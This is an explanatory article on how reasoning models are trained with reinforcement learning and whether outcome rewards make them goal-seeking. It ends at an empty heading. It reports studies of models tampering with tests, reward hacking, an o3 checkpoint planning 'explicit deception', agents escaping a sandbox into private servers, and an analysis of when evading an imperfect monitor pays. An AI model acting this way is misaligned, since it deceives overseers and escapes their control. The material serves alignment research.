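# Building AI reasoning systems without goal-seeking reinforcement learning: the argument, the alternatives and the evidence

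## How are reasoning models trained, and where does reward come in?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives an answer. Developers usually train a network to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and others argue that this second stage produces systems that pursue goals relentlessly, and that developers could get capable reasoning without it.

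### Predicting text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training text supplies the token that in fact came next, and the network incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a text of T tokens the total is

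$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters θ a little at a time to shrink it. The model makes no attempts of its own here and nobody scores any. All the text already exists.

This is pretraining, and it produces a base model. One base model discussed below is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, it has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add four more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page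 is a different task from doing what a user asks.

Pretraining also leaves traces of goals in a model. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own aims, and Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that when a model reproduces their patterns, it also reproduces some of those aims.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to imitate text, using the same penalty, but the set of documents is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Developers build this set from examples of the behaviour they want the model to reproduce. Ouyang's team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the work, and their fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts.

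### Writing out the steps

A base model can reason to some extent with no further training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by changing only the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only an answer, the model replied 27. When the same example included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The working a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and they produced fluent steps that made no sense.

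Two control experiments suggest that the written steps themselves help the model answer correctly. When the prompt asked for a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer.

### Three uses of reward

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own training text, and a score determines how strongly the update pushes it towards or away from each piece. Bengio separates three current uses of reinforcement learning, which differ mainly in what the score measures.

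Human approval was the first kind of reward to be widely used in language models. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then trained the language model with RL, using the reward model's output as the score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But RLHF rewards whatever the raters like, so a model can also earn reward by flattering or fooling them.

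RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems with checkable answers, so a small program can score the responses without raters. Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs and usually gives a reward of 1 only if the function passes every test.

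The third use trains a model to act through tools. In *CriticSearch* (2025), the model writes its reasoning, sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and answers. The update applies only to tokens the model wrote, not to the search results. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) covers mathematics with tools, and a rule-based checker scores each run as a whole. This kind of training makes the tool calls in a run more or less likely depending on how the run ended, so the score shapes the model's actions as well as its sentences.

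### One update, step by step

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). When the answers can be checked, a GRPO update works as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of G attempts at one question.
2. The checker gives each attempt i a reward r_i, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into a weight, the advantage, by comparing it with the rest of the group:

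$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The optimiser makes every token of a positively weighted attempt more probable in its context, and every token of a negatively weighted attempt less probable, in proportion to the weight.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each right attempt therefore gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight weights add up to zero.

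A right answer counts for more when fewer of the attempts are right. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) use a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. RLVR therefore needs questions that the model already gets right sometimes.

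Two mechanisms keep an update from changing the model too much. The first takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones, and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a set range. Sebastian Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* uses 0.8 to 1.2 as an example. The second is a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

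Every token in an attempt gets the attempt's weight. If a right attempt contains a false start that the model later corrected, the false start gets +1.73, just as the correction does. If a wrong attempt contains nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, all ten get −0.58. The update doesn't identify which step mattered. It relies on averages over very many attempts, so habits that appear more often in successes than in failures become more common. Those habits could include checking one's work, or anything else that makes the checker return a 1.

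### How far this is from imitation

SFT and GRPO are mathematically similar. *DeepSeekMath* writes both as one formula, in which a coefficient scales each token's push towards higher probability. SFT uses text from outside the model and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses text the model generates and a coefficient that depends on the reward and can be negative.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that falls between imitation learning and RL. The researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write reasoning for thousands of questions, kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Where the model had failed, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as though there had been no hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice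 test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. Every training step is ordinary fine-tuning on chosen text, but the paper derives the method as an approximation to RL with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, because discarding a failed attempt has the same effect as multiplying its contribution by zero. A developer could accurately describe the code as "imitation learning, no RL", but that description would omit that the training text is selected by whether it reaches the right answer.

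### Scoring results, scoring steps, counting attempts

An outcome reward is a single score for the final result. All the checkers described above give outcome rewards, which don't take into account how an attempt reached its result. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. An outcome reward would have given those two full marks.

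A process reward scores each step. Judging steps is harder than comparing two numbers, and in practice the judge is often another trained network. *DeepSeekMath* tried both outcome and process rewards on a small model and got better results from process rewards. DeepSeek nonetheless used no learned reward model of either kind when it trained its later system on reasoning tasks, because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend) in large-scale training. In the process-reward version of *DeepSeekMath*, a token's weight is the sum of the scores for its own step and every later one. Training can therefore reinforce an early step for leading to a well-scored later step, even though the judge scores the steps one at a time. This matters for any proposal to make training less goal-directed.

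Since attempts vary, researchers also need a measure that allows for several tries. pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and averaging over problems

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

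which is one minus the fraction of k-sized draws that contain no correct attempt. With 50 right out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 comes to 0.948. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 0.94 for the same case, which is what the shortcut 1 − 0.75¹⁰ yields. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.)

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be wide. Codex, the model in that paper, had learned only to predict text and code. It solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Achieving the higher rate requires a way to pick out the attempt that works, in this case the problem's own tests. Researchers disagree about how much of RL's benefit comes from raising a model's pass@1 toward the pass@100 it already had.

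### From o1 to R1-Zero

In 2022, work on prompting showed that models do better when they write out their reasoning, and STaR showed that a model can learn from its own successes. OpenAI brought large-scale RL on the chain of thought to the public in September 2024 with o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. The announcement also reported that o1 kept improving with more RL and with more time to think per question. It did not explain the training, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that month how little explicit information OpenAI had published about it.

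DeepSeek filled much of that gap in January 2025. Its researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 sampled attempts at each. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt, and to 86.7% when the researchers sampled several and took the most common answer. As training went on, the responses grew longer and the model reconsidered its earlier steps more often. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

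The "Zero" in R1-Zero refers to the lack of human-written demonstrations in the second stage of training. The model still did not learn to reason from nothing. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model could already produce plausible solutions because it had seen a lot of mathematical and coding text, and RL could then select among them.

R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in a longer sequence of four stages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the first two as SFT on a few thousand worked examples, then RL with an added reward for staying in one language. The third stage started again from the original base model, with SFT on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by the previous stage. The last was another round of RL, which mixed checkable rewards with learned models of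 helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure to them risked reward hacking. Because imitation and reward alternate, and each stage trains on what the previous one produced, it is hard to tell which stage taught the model a given habit.

Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, most of which describe some version of this recipe. Lambert also calls RL a "load-bearing component" of frontier training.

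### What makes something an agent

The worry about RL concerns agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. In its account, how agentic a system is depends on its intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees.

Intelligence here means knowledge together with the ability to reason from it. Affordances are the actions open to the system. The paper's example of intelligence without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Goal-directedness is a tendency to select outputs because of the future states they bring about. A chess program is strongly goal-directed, but its goals are confined to the board and it can only name moves. A model with a web browser and a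 bank login has wide affordances whatever its goals are.

Splitting agency up this way makes "reasoning without goal-seeking" a coherent aim. Reasoning is part of intelligence, which a developer could in principle increase while keeping goal-directedness low. The separation is not entirely clean, though, because the same paper treats planning as a special kind of reasoning, aimed at predicting which actions would succeed best. A system that reasons well can presumably work out plans for whoever asks, even if it has no tendency to carry them out.

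Bengio says that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand. A system shaped by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded. The argument rests on that behaviour and does not require the system to be conscious.

### Three things "without RL" can mean

In the strictest sense, training a model without reinforcement learning means using no reward at any stage. A base model with worked examples in its prompt qualifies, and so does SFT on solutions that people wrote by hand. STaR does not qualify, and neither do the small models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other companies' models on R1's output. Those small models had no RL for reasoning, but RL had shaped the text they were trained on, and Raschka adds that the models DeepSeek started from had already been through RLHF. Even base models no longer clearly qualify, because DeepSeek found that some of the web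 pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

In a looser sense, "without goal-seeking reinforcement learning" means training without rewarding outcomes. Steps can still be scored, as long as each is judged on its own merits and its score is credited only to that step. Process rewards that meet this condition would qualify, but the *DeepSeekMath* version doesn't, because it also credits a step's score to other steps.

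The third meaning of "without RL" is no reward for effects in the world, and it sorts the methods quite differently. RLHF doesn't qualify, because its scores depend on how answers affected readers' opinions. Training a search agent arguably doesn't either, because queries are reinforced for what they retrieve. R1-Zero's training on mathematics arguably does qualify, because the checker compared a number with an answer key and nothing the model wrote had any other effect. So the best-known demonstration of pure RL for reasoning might count as "without RL" in this sense. Critics of RL can reply that each attempt is itself a sequence of steps, and that training selected those steps for the result they led to. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a habit acquired that way stays inside mathematics problems or spreads to what a model does when it has tools and time.

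## Why would training on results make a system pursue goals relentlessly?

Critics of RL think that habits rewarded on mathematics and code do spread, and that they add up to something dangerous. Their argument runs from the update rule to a system that resists being stopped:

1. Rewarding results strengthens any behaviour that leads to the score, whether or not the designers intended it.
2. On hard tasks, the attempts that succeed tend to be the ones that plan ahead and keep going, so training strengthens planning and persistence.
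3. Planning and persistence carry over to situations unlike the training tasks.
4. A system that persistently pursues goals will also pursue instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any other aim, such as staying in operation.
5. More capable models search better, so they find more routes to a goal, including routes their developers tried to block.

The claim that reward strengthens any route to the score follows from how the update works, provided the model happens to find the route at least once. Three of the claims are empirical: those about which attempts succeed on hard tasks, how far the resulting habits spread, and whether better models also get better at evading rules. The claim about instrumental goals is only partly empirical. It needs little evidence for an ideal planner, since a switched-off planner rarely achieves anything, but researchers have to measure whether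 a trained language model is enough like an ideal planner.

### Where the critics put the blame

Bengio attributes goal-seeking to both stages of training. The base model has already picked up some goals from human text. During RL, the network then learns to predict the effects of its actions and choose those that lead to particular results. The rewards stop when training stops, but the network goes on behaving as if they were still coming. Bengio therefore treats the network as approximately searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and predicts that it will behave like a rational goal-seeker, which would try to stay in operation, learn about the world and gain control over it, though nobody gave it those aims. Human writing is also full of people who want to survive and control their circumstances, so in this account imitating it encourages the same aims as reward does.

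*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitative learning is safer than RL. Whatever the reward function is, RL reinforces "the ruthless and relentless pursuit of a high score on that function", while a model that learned by imitation stays within the range of things people write. That range still includes plenty of bad behaviour. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was badly misaligned, and according to Byrnes it had been through pretraining and SFT but no RL. Sydney was crazy in a human way, whereas the misbehaviour of recent models looks more like ruthless goal-seeking.

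The reasoning behind this is in an earlier post, Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI that could found companies or invent new fields of science would need some way to find actions that work. Byrnes sees only two. Either the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it copies what a skilled person would do. Only the first is ruthless by default. Byrnes worries mainly about a future "brain-like" design built around RL. Today's language models are less of a concern because they get most of their abilities by copying, although RLVR then dilutes the niceness they copied.

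Byrnes admits that it is unclear how fast it does so. In one made-up example, imitation supplies 322 bits of selection and RL supplies only 10, enough to go from solving a task 0.1% of the time to solving it 90% of the time. One reader objected that bits are the wrong measure, because most of what pretraining teaches is trivia, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a model's goals might take very little information to change and matter far more. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too, since a base model that continues "I'm cold" with putting on a coat will do something goal-like once it has tools. Neither estimates the rate of dilution. But Byrnes argues that if RLVR is still a small part of what makes these models capable and already causes obvious problems, adding more of it is a bad sign.

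Another reader asked whether a model could copy the human way of pursuing goals, including social instincts. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and expects to find new sciences inside. The models would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks only judging ideas by their results would work for that long, and that over the centuries this would displace whatever the models had copied from people. His forecast concerns very long runs of learning, so it is weak evidence about a model that has had a few months of RLVR.

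*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), a post written three months after o1 came out, recommends keeping the underlying model as a predictor and handling harder tasks by chaining many calls together in readable text. Each call only has to produce a good next token, so training gives the model no reason to plan ahead or lie strategically, and people can read what passes between the calls. When training rewards final results, planning ahead helps the model get reward, and the intermediate text no longer has to reflect how the model reached its answer. Human ability is also no longer a natural stopping point, because the model is solving problems instead of copying people.

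The critics disagree about whether RLHF contributes to the problem. Byrnes and the 2024 post exclude it, arguing that it makes models more agreeable but not much more capable. Bengio counts it among the causes because raters' approval is itself a goal, and a vague one. They also disagree about what a developer could safely use instead. If a model picks up goals from its training text, as Bengio thinks, a pure language model is only a partial fix.

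### Does the model want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training that selects for high reward doesn't necessarily produce a model that wants reward, though people often assume it does. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network, strengthening the computations that are running when it arrives. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations running at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but its training hasn't strengthened thoughts about buttons, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

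Turner grants that training selects for high reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanied high reward. If a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that mainly pursue it.

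This counts against "pursuit of a high score" taken literally, but much less against the rest of the argument. Turner's robot still tries to get the rubbish into the bin. Turner explains that a clever version would leave the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor. Protecting one's present aims is itself an instrumental goal. A note to the essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. So a critic of RL can agree that reward is not the goal and still worry about whatever goal the training produced.

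Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, and had not analysed RL that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may already have thoughts about them that RL could strengthen. Apollo Research and OpenAI have reported signs of reward-seeking that grow with RLVR, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce this effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

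### Hard tasks and desperate models

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (1a3orn, 2026) suggests two reasons, both admittedly speculative, why success on hard tasks would teach the wrong kind of persistence.

One reason is that training rarely rewards giving up. A model halfway through a coding task, with no legitimate ideas left, could tell the user it is stuck or try to fool the tests. Many training tasks may contain no user, and in those admitting defeat is never rewarded. Developers can add tasks where the right answer is that the file doesn't exist, but if all of those are short, the model can learn to admit failure early and never after ten million tokens of work. Task builders also probably disagree about when a model should stop to ask a question, in which case continuing to work may be the only habit that succeeds across all their tasks. 1a3orn has no direct evidence about how these tasks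 treat users.

The other suggestion is that the damage comes from training on tasks a model can barely do. A model learns most from RL on tasks that it usually fails but gets right at least once in, say, 64 tries, and companies try to buy tasks of that difficulty. Researchers at Anthropic found that when a model repeatedly fails the same tests, an internal state that works like desperation becomes active and makes cheating more likely. Together, these findings imply that models spend much of their RL training in something like desperation. When an attempt succeeds, the update strengthens the desperation along with the solution, even if the checker catches every cheat.

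GRPO's arithmetic partly supports this. If a share p of the attempts at a question is right, each right attempt gets the weight

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 7.94 when one attempt in 64 succeeds. Whatever accompanied a rare success therefore gets a large push. The total over the group goes the other way. With 64 attempts, the right ones together get a weight of 7.94 if only one succeeds and 32 if half do. Hard questions push harder on each success, but they have fewer successes to push on.

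1a3orn cites "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels" to support the idea that a model can learn to cheat from clean data. The researchers told a model that it could write special cases for faulty tests, collected its solutions to Python problems and threw out every solution that gamed a test. They then trained a model on the remaining solutions, with the permission removed from the prompt, and it cheated far more than the baseline. So training can pass on a tendency through the reasoning even when the results are honest. The experiment didn't involve desperation, so that part remains a guess.

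In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the link between struggling and cheating. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which mentioned cheating, and used the difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story as a measure of "task badness". They then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with the tests, and fell afterwards. Subtracting some of it from the model's internal activity cut cheating on one task from 97% of runs to 39%, and adding some on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

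With task badness turned down, Qwen still identified the tests as impossible. When it didn't cheat, it kept submitting legitimate fixes until it reached the submission limit. It was more persistent than it had been without this change, which complicates the argument that persistence is the dangerous habit.

The link between task badness and cheating was also uneven. Among the Qwen runs that never cheated, 73% reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in cheating runs. And because the experiments used finished models, they don't show whether training on hard tasks caused the tendency. If it did, training on easier tasks should reduce it.

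Another explanation, which 1a3orn treats as the standard one, is that a model can pass some training tasks only by cheating. Epoch AI, a research group, found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its own carefully reviewed set of hard problems. OpenAI audited part of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the tasks it checked had tests for features the task description never mentioned. If reviewed test sets have this many faults, training tasks probably do too. A model trained on faulty tasks learns that fooling the grader is sometimes the only way to score. If such tasks account for most of the cheating, the critics' case against training on well-made tasks is much weaker.

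### Right answers and effects in the world

Commenting on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a reader named Seth pointed out that developers were using RL to get correct answers to questions, not to accomplish things in the world, so the usual worries about goal-seeking did not fully apply. The author largely agreed, and ranked RL on real-world tasks as the most dangerous, followed by RL on hard mathematics and then plain language modelling. The author also expected real-world training to become common soon, and it has. Bengio now lists agentic training as one of three standard uses of RL, so Seth's point applies to less of current practice than it did in 2024.

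Seth also conceded that anyone can turn a capable model into an agent by telling it to keep pursuing some goal with the tools it has.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) has some evidence on whether models pursue a score "by any available means". The experiment gave coding agents a test that contradicted their instructions. Two Claude models followed the instructions unprompted. Five other models cheated to pass the test, in 88% of episodes overall. When the researchers added one sentence to tell the agents whether the test or the instructions took priority, no agent cheated in 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

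The result fits better with models that had misjudged which instruction to follow than with models determined to pass the test by any means, which a sentence would be unlikely to stop. It doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader might treat the same sentence as evidence of what the grader will reward.

### Rules as obstacles

In 2026, AI agents working on a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into private servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, asks why a model that seems to understand safety instructions would do such a thing, and answers with an analysis of incentives. An agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose the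 mission is worth R, the penalty is c, the monitor catches a violation with probability d, and the agent succeeds with probability p_break if it breaks the rule and p_keep if it doesn't. Breaking the rule pays, on average, when

$$p_{\text{break}}\,R - d\,c > p_{\text{keep}}\,R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d < \frac{(p_{\text{break}} - p_{\text{keep}})\,R}{c}$$

Suppose the mission is worth 1, the penalty for being caught breaking the rule is 2, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 10% if it keeps it. Training favours breaking the rule unless the monitor catches at least 40% of violations. That threshold rises as it gets harder to succeed while keeping the rule. More training can make this worse, because the agent also gets better at avoiding the monitor.

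Under these incentives, the agent stops treating a safety rule as evidence of what people want and starts treating it as something to get around. Byrnes describes the same shift, from "it's bad to lie" to "it's bad to get caught lying". Separate alignment training may not undo this, because an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect the rule in one and ignore it in the other. This argument covers only what reward favours; how often agents find the violations in real training runs, and how well real monitors catch them, are empirical questions.

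A model can also acquire instrumental goals without any planning of its own. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, observes that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. For instance, a developer who wants working software rewards the model for passing tests.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks safety requires less than many critics assume. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AIs to end up with strange, inhuman drives, but his argument is also relevant to Byrnes's view that imitation is safer because it stays close to human behaviour. Carlsmith agrees that strange drives would be disastrous in a system that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can, but thinks developers should aim instead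 for systems that follow instructions and turn down chances to go rogue. Those motives apply to actions, much as an honest person won't steal, and they could work even if nothing about them were human. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no person would make, and people still find them reliable enough to use.

Baum's analysis is a problem for this view, because rewarding undetected violations weakens the refusals that Carlsmith relies on. Carlsmith also notes that a system with even some long-term aims may look for the nearest option that its scruples don't rule out. Strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and Carlsmith calls relying on them in smarter-than-human systems extremely dangerous. Still, Carlsmith's essay shows that "RL makes models less human" does not by itself imply "RL makes models unsafe", so critics need a further reason to connect the two.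 Imperfect monitoring is a good candidate.

### Reasoning that people can read

Another reader of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argued that RL can make AI easier to oversee. At any given level of ability, this reader preferred a weaker text predictor trained by RL to reason in writing over a stronger predictor that does everything internally, because people can see more of the work. The post's author objected to holding ability fixed, since the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level and RL pushes models past it. Developers can also get written reasoning without this kind of RL by chaining calls to a plain model. The reader conceded that adding RL to a given model makes it riskier, but the two disagree about whether it matters more to compare the same model with and without RL or to compare two equally capable systems.

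The case for readable reasoning also depends on the text reflecting what the model computes. A third reader called the chain of thought a projection of hidden reasoning into words. Outcome rewards do nothing to keep that text readable, and R1-Zero's mixed-language output was a mild example of drift away from readable text. Training with regular paraphrasing could make it harder for a model to encode hidden messages to itself in the wording. Byrnes notes that the reasoning of leading models is odd in places but mostly legible for now, and takes this as a sign that it still comes mostly from imitation.

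Reasoning can be easy to read and still be bad. Baum argues that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning. The agents' reasoning in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* contained excuses of this sort, such as that the tests were "the source of truth" or that the prohibition covered only the normal case. A person reading that reasoning as it was produced could have seen the excuse and stepped in before the agent edited the test.

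## Do models trained this way in fact seek reward?

A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the two aims conflict. Describing such a conflict in a prompt works badly, because models often recognise the scenario as a test. One model, told that a grader and a user preferred different things, chose what the user preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

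Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, who report this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), got round the problem by changing what a model believes before the test begins. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, and the same team points out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that neither implies the other. A model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, with no notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave impeccably as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

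### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method uses coding habits that don't matter, such as whether a programmer builds a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.

1. The researchers invent a world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers comprehensions and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
2. A language model turns each preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model under study on both sets, about 20 million tokens in all.
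3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies write code for the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D the other authority and f the habit, then

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where the first term is the rate of f in the copy that learned "the grader likes f and D doesn't", and the second is the rate in the copy that learned the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with D has a negative gap. The documents describe only what the authorities prefer, never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

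An earlier version that used one authority at a time failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions. Putting two authorities in direct conflict prevents that inference.

When averaging over many tasks, the team replaces each rate R with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

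### The o3 run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, from one RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

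On average, the gap rose over the training run for every pair that included the grader. It changed comparatively little for pairs such as users versus EU law, so it is hard to argue that later checkpoints simply obeyed whatever they had read about. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on realistic agentic exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

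The honesty tests matter more because a loop harms nobody. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
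|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

In one run, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, inferred that the grader would only run the tests, described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

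The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader wanted the task done hardly changed its behaviour, as if it had already assumed this, while learning that the grader wanted honesty changed it a great deal. The result is partly encouraging because the late checkpoint could be very honest, but its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

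The team's prompt-based tests, a cruder measure, barely distinguish the early and late checkpoints. The two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues distrust such tests, for the reason given above. If the tests are more trustworthy than the fine-tuning method, there is much less of a trend to explain.

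Later checkpoints are also more capable. They might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The team examined these explanations and judged that none accounts for the rise, and the flat results for the other pairs support that judgment. The evidence still comes from a single run of a single model family, on mostly short tasks.

### Does the measure work?

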